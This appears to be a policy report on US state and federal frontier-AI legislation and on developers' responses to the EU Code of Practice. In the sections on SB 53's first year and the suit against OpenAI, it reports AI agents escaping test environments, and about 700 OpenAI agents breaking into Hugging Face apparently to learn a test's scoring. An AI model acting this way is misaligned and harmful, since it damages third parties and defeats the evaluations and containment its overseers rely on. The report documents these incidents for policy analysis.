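### The warnings that firms would leave

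Meta's objections had more to do with its business model. It releases open-weight models, and a developer has little control over a model once other people have downloaded it. In a June 2024 letter, reported in the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*, Meta's Rob Sherman complained of "unrealistic obligations on open source providers" and of a duty to meet standards that did not yet exist. Kevin McKinley, who led Meta's California policy work, told the Los Angeles Times (2024) that the bill was hard to fix by amendment. A Reuters story in ThePrint reported that Google also wrote to Wiener with concerns, and that Meta warned the bill could make the state unfavourable to AI development. The Markup (2024) noted that Meta, Microsoft and Google said little about the bill's whistleblower protections in their long letters.

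Investors made the most detailed case that companies would move. Andreessen Horowitz (2024), a venture capital firm with stakes in nearly 100 AI companies, warned Wiener in a letter that SB 1047 could join a series of government decisions that had driven technology companies to leave the state. The firm cited Apple, HP and Tesla, which had moved their headquarters to other states or built large sites there. None had done so to escape an AI safety rule, so the examples show only that technology companies can move.

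Andreessen Horowitz and Wiener disagreed about whether a developer could avoid the bill by leaving California. The firm pointed out that the bill did not require a developer to have any connection with the state. Courts presume that a state's laws stop at its borders, so the firm argued that a developer could escape by leaving. Wiener had said the bill would reach developers outside the state. The same question remains open under SB 53.

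Representative Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, warned in a letter published by the committee's Democrats that companies might incorporate elsewhere or "simply not release models in California". She noted that Meta had recently withheld some models from Europe. Because Newsom vetoed the bill, her warning was never tested.

### The veto

In his veto message, Newsom wrote that SB 1047 could give the public a false sense of security because it covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller ones might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored how a system was used, so strict standards would apply to even the most basic functions of a large model. He wanted rules based on evidence of what AI systems could do, and he worried about "curtailing the very innovation that fuels advancement". He rejected the argument that California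 should leave the matter to Congress.

A year later he signed SB 53, which has the same computing threshold and, for most duties, adds a revenue threshold. It does not distinguish between high-risk and routine uses either. The objections about scope therefore apply at least as strongly to the law he signed as to the bill he vetoed. The biggest change was in how much the state required of developers, which suggests that this mattered more to him than which models the bill covered.

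### The expert report and the narrower law

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts for recommendations. Its leaders were Fei-Fei Li of Stanford University, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment and Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley. Li had been a prominent opponent of SB 1047, according to TIME's *California AI Policy Report Warns of ‘Irreversible Harms’*.

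The group published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) in June 2025. It recommended that developers disclose their risks and precautions, and compared the danger of secrecy to the tobacco industry's concealment of what it knew about lung cancer. It also recommended requiring developers to report serious incidents and letting users report them voluntarily. It suggested that whistleblowers might need protection even when a company had broken its own safety policy but no law. The report favoured independent evaluation, and it advised against using company size to decide whom to regulate, because small companies such as China's DeepSeek had built powerful models.

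The governor's report did not cover liability in depth. Stein and Harris (2025), in *California Governor's Report Sidesteps AI Liability*, criticised the omission and feared that legislators would now expect Newsom to veto any bill that made developers pay for harm.

Wiener rewrote SB 53 to follow the report, and then cut it back to meet opponents' objections. By early September 2025, amendments had:

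- removed independent audits, which would have begun in 2030;
- raised the revenue threshold for the main duties from $100 million to $500 million;
- cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million;
- limited several kinds of reportable incident to those that caused actual harm;
- removed contractors from the whistleblower protections, so that outside testers and auditors lost them;
- allowed developers to keep assessments of models they use internally out of public view.

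Two of these changes went against the experts' report, which had supported independent evaluation and warned against thresholds based on company size. *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributed the weakening to lobbying by the technology industry.

### Anthropic's support and OpenAI's alternative

Anthropic was the only leading developer on the Assembly committee's list of supporters. OpenAI, Google and Meta were listed neither as supporters nor as opponents. In its letter of support, Anthropic said the bill would require practices that it and several rivals already followed. It argued that without such a law, developers might feel growing pressure to weaken their safety and disclosure work to compete, and that the bill would give them "a level playing field".

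OpenAI asked for a way around the state's requirements. In a letter to Newsom of 11 August, its chief global affairs officer proposed that California treat developers as compliant if they either "sign onto a parallel regulatory framework" like the EU's Code of Practice or enter a safety agreement with a relevant federal agency (Lehane, 2025, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*). OpenAI had announced the week before that it would sign the Code, and it already had an agreement with the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

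Under this proposal, signing would have been enough, although it creates no presumption of compliance in the EU itself. A company could also have used a voluntary agreement with the federal centre to satisfy a compulsory state law.

Lehane also argued that Chinese companies were unlikely to obey American state laws and would gain if those laws burdened their American competitors. His proposal would not have bound Chinese companies either. It would only have reduced what OpenAI had to do, so it was not an offer to accept a rule that also bound its rivals, although his argument sounds like one. He also asked the state to spare small developers a liability regime "that pushes them out of California".

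SB 53 gave OpenAI part of what it wanted, but on stricter terms. The Office of Emergency Services may accept compliance with a federal law, regulation or guidance document in place of the state's incident-reporting rules, but only if the federal standard is at least as strict. The law has no similar provision for the EU Code.

The trade groups continued to object. The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association, whose members include Google and Meta, jointly opposed the bill unless it was amended further. They called a $1 million fine excessive for what might be a paperwork error and asked for at least 60 days to correct violations before facing a penalty. The Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group opposed the bill outright.

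In the joint letter, the trade groups also complained that the revenue threshold left out small developers of powerful models, and gave DeepSeek as an example. A year earlier, Andreessen Horowitz had attacked SB 1047 for burdening start-ups. Established companies and investors in new ones had opposite interests, and each side asked for the scope that suited it. The trade groups' demand is consistent with wanting their rivals to be regulated, but they also asked for lighter duties.

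### Whether firms changed their minds or the law became cheaper

The table compares both bills with what Anthropic had asked for in July 2024.

| | SB 1047 as vetoed | Anthropic's request, July 2024 | SB 53 as signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contents of the safety plan | Developer's choice, subject to a duty of reasonable care | Developer's choice | Developer's choice |
| State action before harm | Court orders to enforce any duty | Only for missing, false or ignored plans, or imminent catastrophe | Fines for missing, false or ignored plans and unreported incidents |
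| Liability after a catastrophe | Shared by the developer in some cases | Shared if a poor plan contributed | No new liability |
| New regulator | Board of Frontier Models | None | None |
| Time to report an incident | 72 hours | 15 days | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Whistleblowing contractors | Protected | Not protected | Not protected |
| Checks on cloud customers | Required | Dropped | Dropped |

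SB 53 closely resembles Anthropic's earlier proposal, except that it is more lenient on liability. Anthropic did not have to change its mind to support the bill, and supporting it cost the company little, given its existing practice. Its cautious approval of SB 1047 is better evidence that it would accept a costly standard, because that bill included audits and shared liability.

OpenAI and the trade groups do not seem to have changed their minds in 2025 either. They still wanted the state to do less, even though the maximum fine under SB 53 was a tenth of the smallest maximum for a first violation under SB 1047. But SB 53 met less opposition. An earlier version had passed the Senate by 37 votes to none, and no large developer campaigned against the bill as OpenAI and Meta had against SB 1047. So most of the difference between 2024 and 2025 came from the law becoming less expensive for developers.

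### The law's first year

SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft had already adopted safety frameworks, so the main change for them was that breaking a published promise could now lead to a fine. The American Enterprise Institute considers compulsory transparency the right way to start, because detailed rules can't keep up with the technology.

It is too early to judge how strictly California will enforce the law. The state's first public summaries of incident and whistleblower reports are not due until January 2027, and they will not name companies. In November 2026 Ziosi and colleagues were still advising the state on basic questions, such as how detailed a framework must be and how officials should sort incident reports. They regard SB 53 as a critical first step. Their group included Cuéllar, who had helped design the "trust but verify" approach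 they were assessing.

Moses (2026) argues in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, a post on the forum LessWrong, that developers' own reports consistently underestimate threats and leave out important events, though he does not document the claim case by case. The duty to report incidents has a larger gap. In the summer of 2026 AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic escaped from test environments and attacked other organisations' computers. These attacks were the most alarming events of the law's first year, but they did not clearly meet SB 53's high bar for reporting, which CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) describes. The legislature had narrowed the definition of a reportable incident in September 2025 to satisfy opponents.

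There is no sign that a frontier developer has left California because of SB 53. OpenAI and Anthropic are still in San Francisco. The warnings of 2024 were about a more demanding bill, so this doesn't disprove them. SB 53 costs established developers so little that it gave them no reason to leave.

### New York and Illinois

New York and Illinois have followed with laws of their own, which Ziosi and colleagues say SB 53 inspired. New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in 2025, was stricter than SB 53. It required developers to report incidents within 72 hours, protected contractors, and set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated the maximum fines down to $1 million and $3 million before signing the act that December. It takes effect in January 2027.

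Illinois went further than California on audits. In *United States*, a lawyer's summary of the new state rules, Tam reports that developers in Illinois will need an independent compliance audit every year from 2028. California had removed a similar requirement, which would have started in 2030, from SB 53. Illinois has therefore added to the rules it copied from California a duty that developers had avoided there. A company already audited for Illinois has less reason to resist the same audit in California.

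Neither state has San Francisco's concentration of AI companies, so their legislators have less to fear if developers threaten to relocate, and the developers want customers in both states.

### The return of the vetoed ideas

Newsom's position changed in September 2026. He signed SB 813 and AB 1405, the laws on independent verifiers and registered auditors, but neither requires developers to be audited. Under SB 813, a developer that volunteers for an audit can mention it in court if someone sues over harm from its AI. The state has until May 2027 to set criteria for the verifiers, and the auditor registry begins in 2029.

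On 18 September, after the summer's attacks, Newsom issued an executive order. He told state agencies to speed up this work and to recommend how California might require outside evaluators, a kill switch and wider incident reporting. SB 1047 had contained versions of all three.

The agencies, advised by four outside experts, answered in November with a report called *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*. None of its proposals is law yet. They would move California much closer to the European approach, and in some respects beyond it:

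- The state would set minimum standards for safety and security.
- State-licensed auditors would examine developers throughout training and release, with access to staff and information, and would give the state their findings unredacted. The company would have to prove that it complied.
- Developers would report any loss of control over a model, whether or not it hurt anyone. For most incidents the deadline would be 48 hours.
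- Officials could order an immediate shutdown if they had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe.
- The state could cap the share of computing power that a company devotes to having AI carry out AI research.

The last proposal concerns recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design their own successors without human input. In *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, Wiblin strongly supports the cap and explains that companies would report every quarter how they divide their computing power. He warns that companies could avoid the cap by relabelling research unless the law defines AI research carefully.

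UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* describes restrictions on the shutdown power. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removed the danger and lift the order once the danger had passed. A developer could ask a court to suspend the order but would have to obey it in the meantime.

The report also considers who should choose the auditors. Rif Saurous, who works for the evaluator METR, told a Senate hearing that auditors feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the developers that give them access, according to CalMatters. The report suggests that the state might assign auditors itself and revoke the licences of any that lose their independence. Another change would close the gap that the trade groups complained about in 2025. AVERI, a non-profit that promotes AI auditing, says in the Governor of California's *What they are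 saying* (2026) that a company that spends heavily on AI research would come under the main duties whatever its revenue.

### The suit against OpenAI and the developers' response

The summer's most serious incident took place in July, when OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR found that about 700 agents had joined the attack, mostly, it appears, to learn how the test's scoring worked.

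California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. The state calls the attack a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times article *California sues OpenAI* (2026). SB 53 would be a weak basis for such a claim, because it does not make a developer liable for the harm its model causes. SB 1047 would have tied liability to the quality of a developer's precautions, but only for catastrophic harm.

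Developers have reacted more warmly to the new proposals than to SB 1047. Cuéllar, who co-led the 2025 expert group and is now Anthropic's chief global affairs officer, told CalMatters that Anthropic was encouraged by the report's support for independent evaluation. The statement did not endorse the shutdown power or the cap on AI-led research. Anthropic and OpenAI had already said they would commit to third-party monitoring, and according to Wiblin, their chief executives have called for outside evaluators inside every frontier company.

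This is a real change for OpenAI, which in 2024 opposed a bill that required audits. The shift is smaller for Anthropic, because Amodei had told Newsom in August 2024 that more prescriptive rules might make sense in as little as two or three years, once best practices were clearer. The attacks, public alarm and faster progress are more likely causes than cheaper compliance, since the November proposals ask for more than SB 1047 did. In September 2026 Amodei called for the whole industry to slow down, and several other industry leaders endorsed this.

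So far, though, the two companies have supported only part of the package, and only in principle. Calling for evaluators in every company is easier than accepting a particular bill, with its costs and penalties. Moses expects developers to resist letting the government shut down their models, but thinks they could well support carefully written safety requirements.

The legislature returns on 7 December, and Newsom's successor, Xavier Becerra, takes office in January. Becerra has promised to put standards, independent verification, incident reporting and shutdown authority into law, but he did not mention the cap on AI-led research. An ordinary bill passed in 2027 would take effect in January 2028. A bill passed by a two-thirds majority in both houses could take effect at once, and one passed by a simple majority in a special session could take effect about three months after the session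 ends. Wiblin thinks developers couldn't move their researchers out of the state that quickly. He expects any company that resists to go to court instead and argue that the law violates free speech, reaches beyond California's borders or allows shutdowns without due process.

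## Colorado and the attempts to override state AI laws

An AI developer challenged the Colorado AI Act of 2024 in court, the federal government also opposed it, and the state replaced it before it took effect. The Act dealt with discrimination by software that helps decide who gets a job, a loan or a home, rather than with catastrophic risk. But it is a rare case of an American state passing a binding AI standard and then withdrawing it.

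### What the 2024 law required

The Act covered "high-risk" AI systems, meaning those used in "consequential decisions" about matters such as education, employment, housing, lending, insurance and health care. Developers of these systems and businesses that used them had to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination. The Act also called for risk-management programmes, impact assessments, notices to consumers, and rights to correct data and appeal decisions (Consumer Finance Monitor, 2026). Only the state's Attorney General could enforce it.

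These duties applied to far more businesses than California's SB 53 does. A hospital or bank that bought a scoring tool from a supplier had duties of its own.

Governor Jared Polis signed the Act with reservations. He said it created a "complex compliance regime", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026), and he asked the legislature to revise it before its planned start in February 2026. Legislators could not agree on a revision in their regular 2025 session, and in a special session later that year they only postponed the start to 30 June 2026. In October 2025, Polis set up a working group, which published a proposal in mid-March 2026.

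### The lawsuits and the replacement

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued on 9 April. Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* lists its main arguments: the Act restricted free speech, regulated companies outside Colorado and burdened trade between states, was too vague, and violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. The speech argument treats building a model as an "expressive act". On that view, JURIST's *Colorado sued by xAI over supposed constitutional violations in new AI bill* explains, Colorado would be forcing xAI to change its training data and the standing instructions it gives its models in order to match the state's opinions.

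The federal Justice Department moved to join the suit on 24 April, its first intervention in a case against a state AI law, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). The Justice Department (2026) argued that the Act violated equal protection because it required companies to prevent unintended differences in outcomes between groups while exempting some discrimination meant to increase diversity. That argument would be of little use against a law on catastrophic risk such as SB 53, but xAI's arguments about speech and interstate trade could be reused more easily.

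Colorado's Attorney General agreed to hold off enforcement while the court considered xAI's request to block the Act, and on 27 April a judge made the agreement a court order. No court decided whether the Act was constitutional. Legislators introduced a replacement, SB26-189, on 1 May. It passed the Senate 34 to 1 and the House 57 to 6, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). Polis signed it on 14 May, and it takes effect in January 2027.

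| | 2024 Act | 2026 replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Duty of care against discrimination | Yes | Removed |
| Risk-management programme and impact assessments | Yes | Removed |
| Notice to consumers | Yes | Yes, with an explanation within 30 days of an unfavourable decision |
| Correction and appeal | Yes | Correction of wrong data; human review where commercially reasonable |
| Enforcement | Attorney General | Attorney General, who until 2030 must usually allow 60 days to fix a violation |

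The replacement law also requires developers to give their business customers documents on a system's intended uses, training data and known limits. Existing discrimination law still applies, and the new law sets out how courts should divide the blame between a developer and its customer. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a privacy group, objected that the new law removed important safety and testing requirements (EPIC, 2026).

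Colorado dropped a duty to take reasonable care and kept duties to disclose, as California did when it moved from its vetoed bill to SB 53.

### Why Colorado retreated

The lawsuits cannot explain the replacement law's content because they came too late. The working group published its proposal more than three weeks before xAI sued, and the legislature adopted it nearly verbatim, according to Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation*. The suits may have helped the bill pass, since the state had less reason to defend the old law while facing xAI and the Justice Department in court. But legislators were already under pressure to act because of the old law's June start date. The working group also faced a wider federal threat, because in December 2025 President Trump had ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws.

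Polis complained about the Act's complexity on the day he signed it, and the law firm Shook, Hardy & Bacon describes the duties that the state later removed as vague. A small employer using a hiring tool would have had trouble knowing what "reasonable care" required. However, if the legislature had only wanted clarity, it could have defined the duty more precisely or exempted small businesses instead of abolishing the duty for everyone.

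Competition for business probably explains part of that choice. Polis's office said the replacement would "keep Colorado a top state for innovation and entrepreneurship" (MLex, *Colorado Gov. Polis signs legislation amending state's AI law*, 2026), and its sponsors promised not to burden developers or the businesses that use AI. These statements show that officials cared about the state's reputation with companies, but not that companies would have left. The Act applied to anyone doing business in Colorado, so a developer with customers there could not have escaped it by moving its headquarters. The state also dropped the duty before anyone could measure what it cost.

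Cost and complexity therefore seem to have mattered most, and the lawsuits added urgency at the end. Most of the affected businesses were users of AI, so the case is better evidence of how employers and lenders react to a broad duty than of how frontier developers react to safety rules.

### Utah and Connecticut

Utah's HB 286 was much closer to SB 53. It had almost the same thresholds and the same core duties to publish a safety plan and report incidents within 15 days. Unlike SB 53, it also required child-protection plans for large chatbots that minors were likely to use.

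The Utah bill's author was Doug Fiefia, a Republican and former Google sales manager. A House committee approved it without dissent. On 12 February 2026 the White House wrote to the Republican leader of the state Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill then died in the Senate. It would have added little to large developers' costs, since California already required much the same of them. The word "unfixable" suggests that the White House objected to Utah regulating frontier AI at all.

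Connecticut's SB 5, a broader AI law, met opposition from industry instead. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group that had also opposed SB 53, spoke against it in March and in May asked Governor Ned Lamont to veto it. The group warned of a "fragmented regulatory environment". Lamont, a Democrat, signed the bill.

The difference probably has more to do with party politics than with the merits of the two bills. A Republican White House has influence over Republican legislators in Utah that a trade group does not have over a Democratic governor. The letter does not seem to have hurt Fiefia with voters, who chose him over a sitting state senator in June by 69.5% to 30.5%. He plans to reintroduce the bill in the coming session, according to *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026).

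### From a moratorium to a federal bill

A federal law could override all state AI laws at once, which would be faster than stopping state bills one at a time. Republicans in Congress first tried this in 2025 by putting a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws in a large budget bill. State lawmakers, attorneys general, consumer advocates and some Republicans objected, according to eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance*. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. That November, House Republican leaders tried to add an override of state AI laws to the annual defence bill.

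Trump then acted without Congress, signing Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, but this one created a Justice Department task force with the "sole responsibility" of challenging state AI laws. It also barred states with "onerous" AI laws from part of a federal broadband fund. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard".

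The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, took a different approach on 1 July, when it voted 2 to 0 to seek comments on a proposed policy statement. The statement, described in Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), would treat a law like Colorado's as already preempted wherever it conflicted with federal regulation. The privacy group EPIC replied that the FTC has no authority to preempt state law, and by then Colorado had already replaced its law.

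Meanwhile, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, were working on a compromise. Trahan had attacked the November 2025 attempt as a ban on state regulation. Their June 2026 draft, the Great American AI Act, would have suspended state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In return, large developers would have had to prepare risk plans before releasing models. A group of 203 state lawmakers from 42 states, including Fiefia, signed a letter against the suspension because they feared that technology companies would use it in court to get state laws struck down.

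### The FRONTIER Act

Obernolte and Trahan narrowed the override and introduced a new bill, H.R. 9925, on 23 July. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) borrows much from SB 53, including its definition of catastrophic risk, but would require more. It would count loss of control over a model as a critical safety incident even if nobody was hurt.

The bill has two tiers of large developer, defined by revenue and AI development spending over the previous three years. A "large" developer, with revenue above $50 million and spending of at least $1 billion, would have to publish a safety framework that met federal minimum requirements, follow it, and hire an independent auditor each year to check that it did. A "very large" developer, with revenue above $5 billion and spending of at least $10 billion, would also face an assessment by a federally licensed organisation. The assessors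 would judge whether its framework and safeguards were adequate by asking whether a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk, a judgement that SB 53 leaves to the developer.

In exchange, Broadband Breakfast reports, section 9(b) would stop states from adding their own duties for AI developers on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. The same subjects were the core of Utah's bill. States could still protect minors, regulate businesses that use AI, and set conditions for their own purchases.

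Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, pointed out that the override would start at once and never expire, while the federal system of auditors would take years to set up. It also objected that the developer would still decide whether to release a dangerous model.

On 19 November, after the midterm elections, Trahan published an outline that replaced this override with floor preemption, under which stricter state laws would survive. Deciding which laws were stricter would be hard. A state might require reports within 48 hours but count fewer events as incidents than federal law does, and a court would then have to decide which law was more protective.

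Democrats won both chambers in the midterms, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. Trahan may go ahead without Obernolte, who has not yet agreed to the changes. Her new version would also require disclosure and audits of AI systems that help build their successors. Neither chamber has passed the bill, and it lapses when the current Congress ends in early January, so she would have to reintroduce it. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so Democrats would need Republican support, and Trump could veto whatever passed.

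### Do differing state laws burden firms?

A company can often deal with differing state laws by following the strictest one everywhere. The best argument for a single national rule is that this doesn't always work. CCIA's president, Matt Schruers, gives the example of online safety laws that require a service to check users' ages while restricting the personal data it could use to do so. States may also define AI products differently, so a company needs legal advice in each state just to learn whether a law applies. That advice costs a start-up roughly as much as it costs Google. Schruers warns that some services may withdraw from states where complying is too hard.

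The number of laws adds to the uncertainty. CCIA counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, and 131 of them became law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). CCIA's chief economist, Trevor Wagener, estimated in November 2025 that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035.

About $561 billion of that figure, or 94%, is extra tax revenue that Wagener expects from faster adoption of AI, rather than the cost of complying with state laws. He assumes that state laws slow adoption, that overriding them would speed it up, and that faster adoption would make the economy more productive and so raise tax receipts. If the extra revenue were half what he expects, the total would fall to about $320 billion. The assumptions are CCIA's own, and its members would benefit from preemption.

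The argument is also weaker for frontier developers than for other businesses, such as a lender using AI in 20 states. Few of those 131 laws concern catastrophic risk. The frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois overlap heavily and apply mainly to very large companies, and a developer can handle most of the differences between them by meeting the strictest version.

Alan Butler, who heads EPIC, accepts that a federal law could bring consistency but wants Congress to match the strongest state protections in it. Courts could then settle direct conflicts between state and federal rules case by case. Companies tend to complain both that state rules differ and that they are too strict. One strict national rule should satisfy a company that objects only to the differences, but not one that objects to strictness.

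### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, while Congress was debating binding duties, Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, under which the companies accepted voluntary duties. "Super intelligence" is the administration's name for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the company signatories as Sundar Pichai for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for the chipmaker Nvidia.

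Under the two-page accord, companies should monitor their models for dangerous abilities and stop them from breaking into computer systems. They should also have an internal team check that these controls work, hire an outside auditor or evaluator to do the same, and have an independent board committee oversee the results. The part about break-ins followed the summer's incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic and a similar disclosure by Meta.

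The accord is voluntary. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. It names no common auditor or testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes, so each company can choose its own.

The accord originally had no deadlines. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists those the White House announced on 3 December. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will "aim" to have held a board committee meeting to review compliance. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

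The accord puts the leading American developers on nearly equal terms, since they made the same promises on the same day. But it sets no penalty for breaking those promises, and the developers' Chinese competitors did not sign it. SB 53 could give some of the promises legal force if developers write them into the safety frameworks they publish in California.

### What developers offered for a single national rule

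The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports that many technology companies have wanted preemption. OpenAI's proposal to California in 2025 offered only voluntary agreements in place of the state's rules. Trade groups have been clearer about the state laws they want removed than about the federal duties they would accept instead. Schruers says the objective is a harmonised national approach, not preemption for its own sake.

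The July version of the FRONTIER Act tested that position. It offered developers one national rule on the three main subjects of the frontier laws, in exchange for compulsory audits and, for the largest companies, an outside judgement of their safeguards. Five days after the bill's introduction, the office of Rep. Lori Trahan published *What They're Saying*, which contained praise from nine organisations. All were policy or research groups, and neither CCIA nor any AI developer was among them. A missing endorsement is weak evidence of opposition, since companies often wait for a final text or negotiate in private. The November version is worse for developers, because they would take on the federal duties and still face stricter state laws.

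The leading developers' most substantial commitment is to the outside auditing in the accord, and they did not make it conditional on preemption. The accord says that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law, and that the companies commit to them regardless.

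## The European Union: developers that signed, refused or withheld products

The companies behind the White House accord made promises that no law required, but the EU's AI Act is binding. Since August 2025, its duties for general-purpose models have applied to every developer that offers a new model in the EU. Developers could respond by signing the Code of Practice, by refusing to sign and showing their compliance some other way, or by keeping a product out of Europe.

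### The companies that signed

About 26 companies initially signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, Kroet (2025) reported for Euronews on 1 August 2025. In September 2026, the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI from the United States and Mistral AI from France. Eight organisations, none of them a leading developer, had dropped off the list since the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) reproduced it in December 2025. Neither Meta nor any major Chinese developer was on the September list.

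xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, so it has to show in other ways that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright duties. When xAI announced this in July 2025, it said that it supported AI safety but that the copyright provisions went too far and other parts of the rules would harm innovation. A company worried mainly about losing a race should have objected most to the safety chapter, because safety testing can delay a release. Google signed all three chapters with similar reservations. Its president of global affairs, Kent Walker, warned that the Act and the Code could slow AI in Europe if they departed from existing copyright law, delayed approvals or exposed trade secrets.

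The signatories did not wait for Meta or the Chinese developers. This is only weak evidence that they accept the rules unconditionally, because the Act binds those rivals whether they sign or not. A company that signed took on few duties that its competitors in Europe did not already have.

### What a signature is worth

The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* offered signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty than they would have if they proved their compliance in other ways. Signatories can show the AI Office that they comply by following the Code, which the Commission has already accepted as adequate. They also belong to a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, on applying the Code consistently, which gives them a chance to influence how its vaguer passages are interpreted.

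A company could want these benefits even if it disliked the Act. Signing the Code shows that a developer prefers one way of complying to another, but is little evidence that it supports the law. OpenAI has expressed more support than it needed to. Its *A Primer on the EU AI Act* gave two reasons for complying: the law requires it, and the law's goal fits the company's mission. On 31 July 2026, two days before the Commission's enforcement powers began, OpenAI's *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* (2026) endorsed the Code again and asked for rules that were "pragmatic, proportionate and risk-based", wording that leaves OpenAI room to oppose almost any particular rule.

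### What changed in the published safety frameworks

The Code requires developers of the most capable models to always consider four kinds of risk: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation, such as using a model to distort public opinion during an election. When the Code appeared, no company's safety framework fully covered all four, according to AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety*.

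Manipulation is the most useful of the four for measuring the Code's effect. California's definition of catastrophic risk does not include it, so a developer that added it to its framework was not doing so to satisfy SB 53. Digital Watch's *Google DeepMind updates AI safety framework for advanced risks* reports that Google DeepMind added a danger threshold for manipulation. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025) dates that version of the framework to 22 September 2025, about seven weeks after Google signed the Code. The timing suggests that the Code prompted the change, though Google may have planned it anyway.

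The evidence on OpenAI is stronger. In April 2025, when it was free to choose which risks to track, the company removed persuasion from its main safety policy, the Preparedness Framework. It took the subject up again in May 2026, listing manipulation as one of four risk categories in a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to meet the requirements of both SB 53 and the Code.

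OpenAI's new section on manipulation is thin. OpenAI sets out three tiers of danger each for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, with examples of what a model in each tier could do. It has no tiers for manipulation, calls its approach exploratory, and argues that monitoring after release will often work better than testing beforehand. So far the Code has made OpenAI discuss manipulation but not define an unacceptable level of it.

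The same document shows which duties OpenAI applies across markets and which it limits to the EU. OpenAI publishes a single account of its risk tiers and safeguards for California and Europe. But its duty to update a model's risk report when the evidence changes applies only to models subject to the AI Act. Its Irish subsidiary is responsible for complying with the Code, and the subsidiary's board oversees systemic risk for EU purposes. A model's safeguards are much harder to vary by country than a reporting schedule.

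Companies that signed the Code have still published frameworks of uneven quality. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria taken from AI practice and from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere, a Canadian developer, scored lowest, at 8%. Both had signed the Code. A company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54%, so many of the gaps were in areas where another company had done better.

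Stelling and colleagues scored what the companies promised in their documents, which may differ from what the companies do. They also finished scoring before the Commission could fine anyone. The public sees only part of the material, since a signatory sends its full framework to the AI Office and may publish only a summary. OpenAI describes its *Frontier Governance Framework* as such a summary.

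### Meta's refusal

Meta announced on 18 July 2025 that it would not sign the Code. Joel Kaplan, its chief global affairs officer, wrote that the Code created legal uncertainty for developers and contained measures that went far beyond the AI Act, though he did not say which ones. He added that this overreach would hold back frontier AI in Europe and the European companies that wanted to build on it.

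Open-weight models may explain some of the disagreement. The Commission expects developers to monitor a model once it is on the market, which is much harder if it is open-weight. Meta had made a similar complaint about California's SB 1047. But Mistral signed even though it also releases open-weight models.

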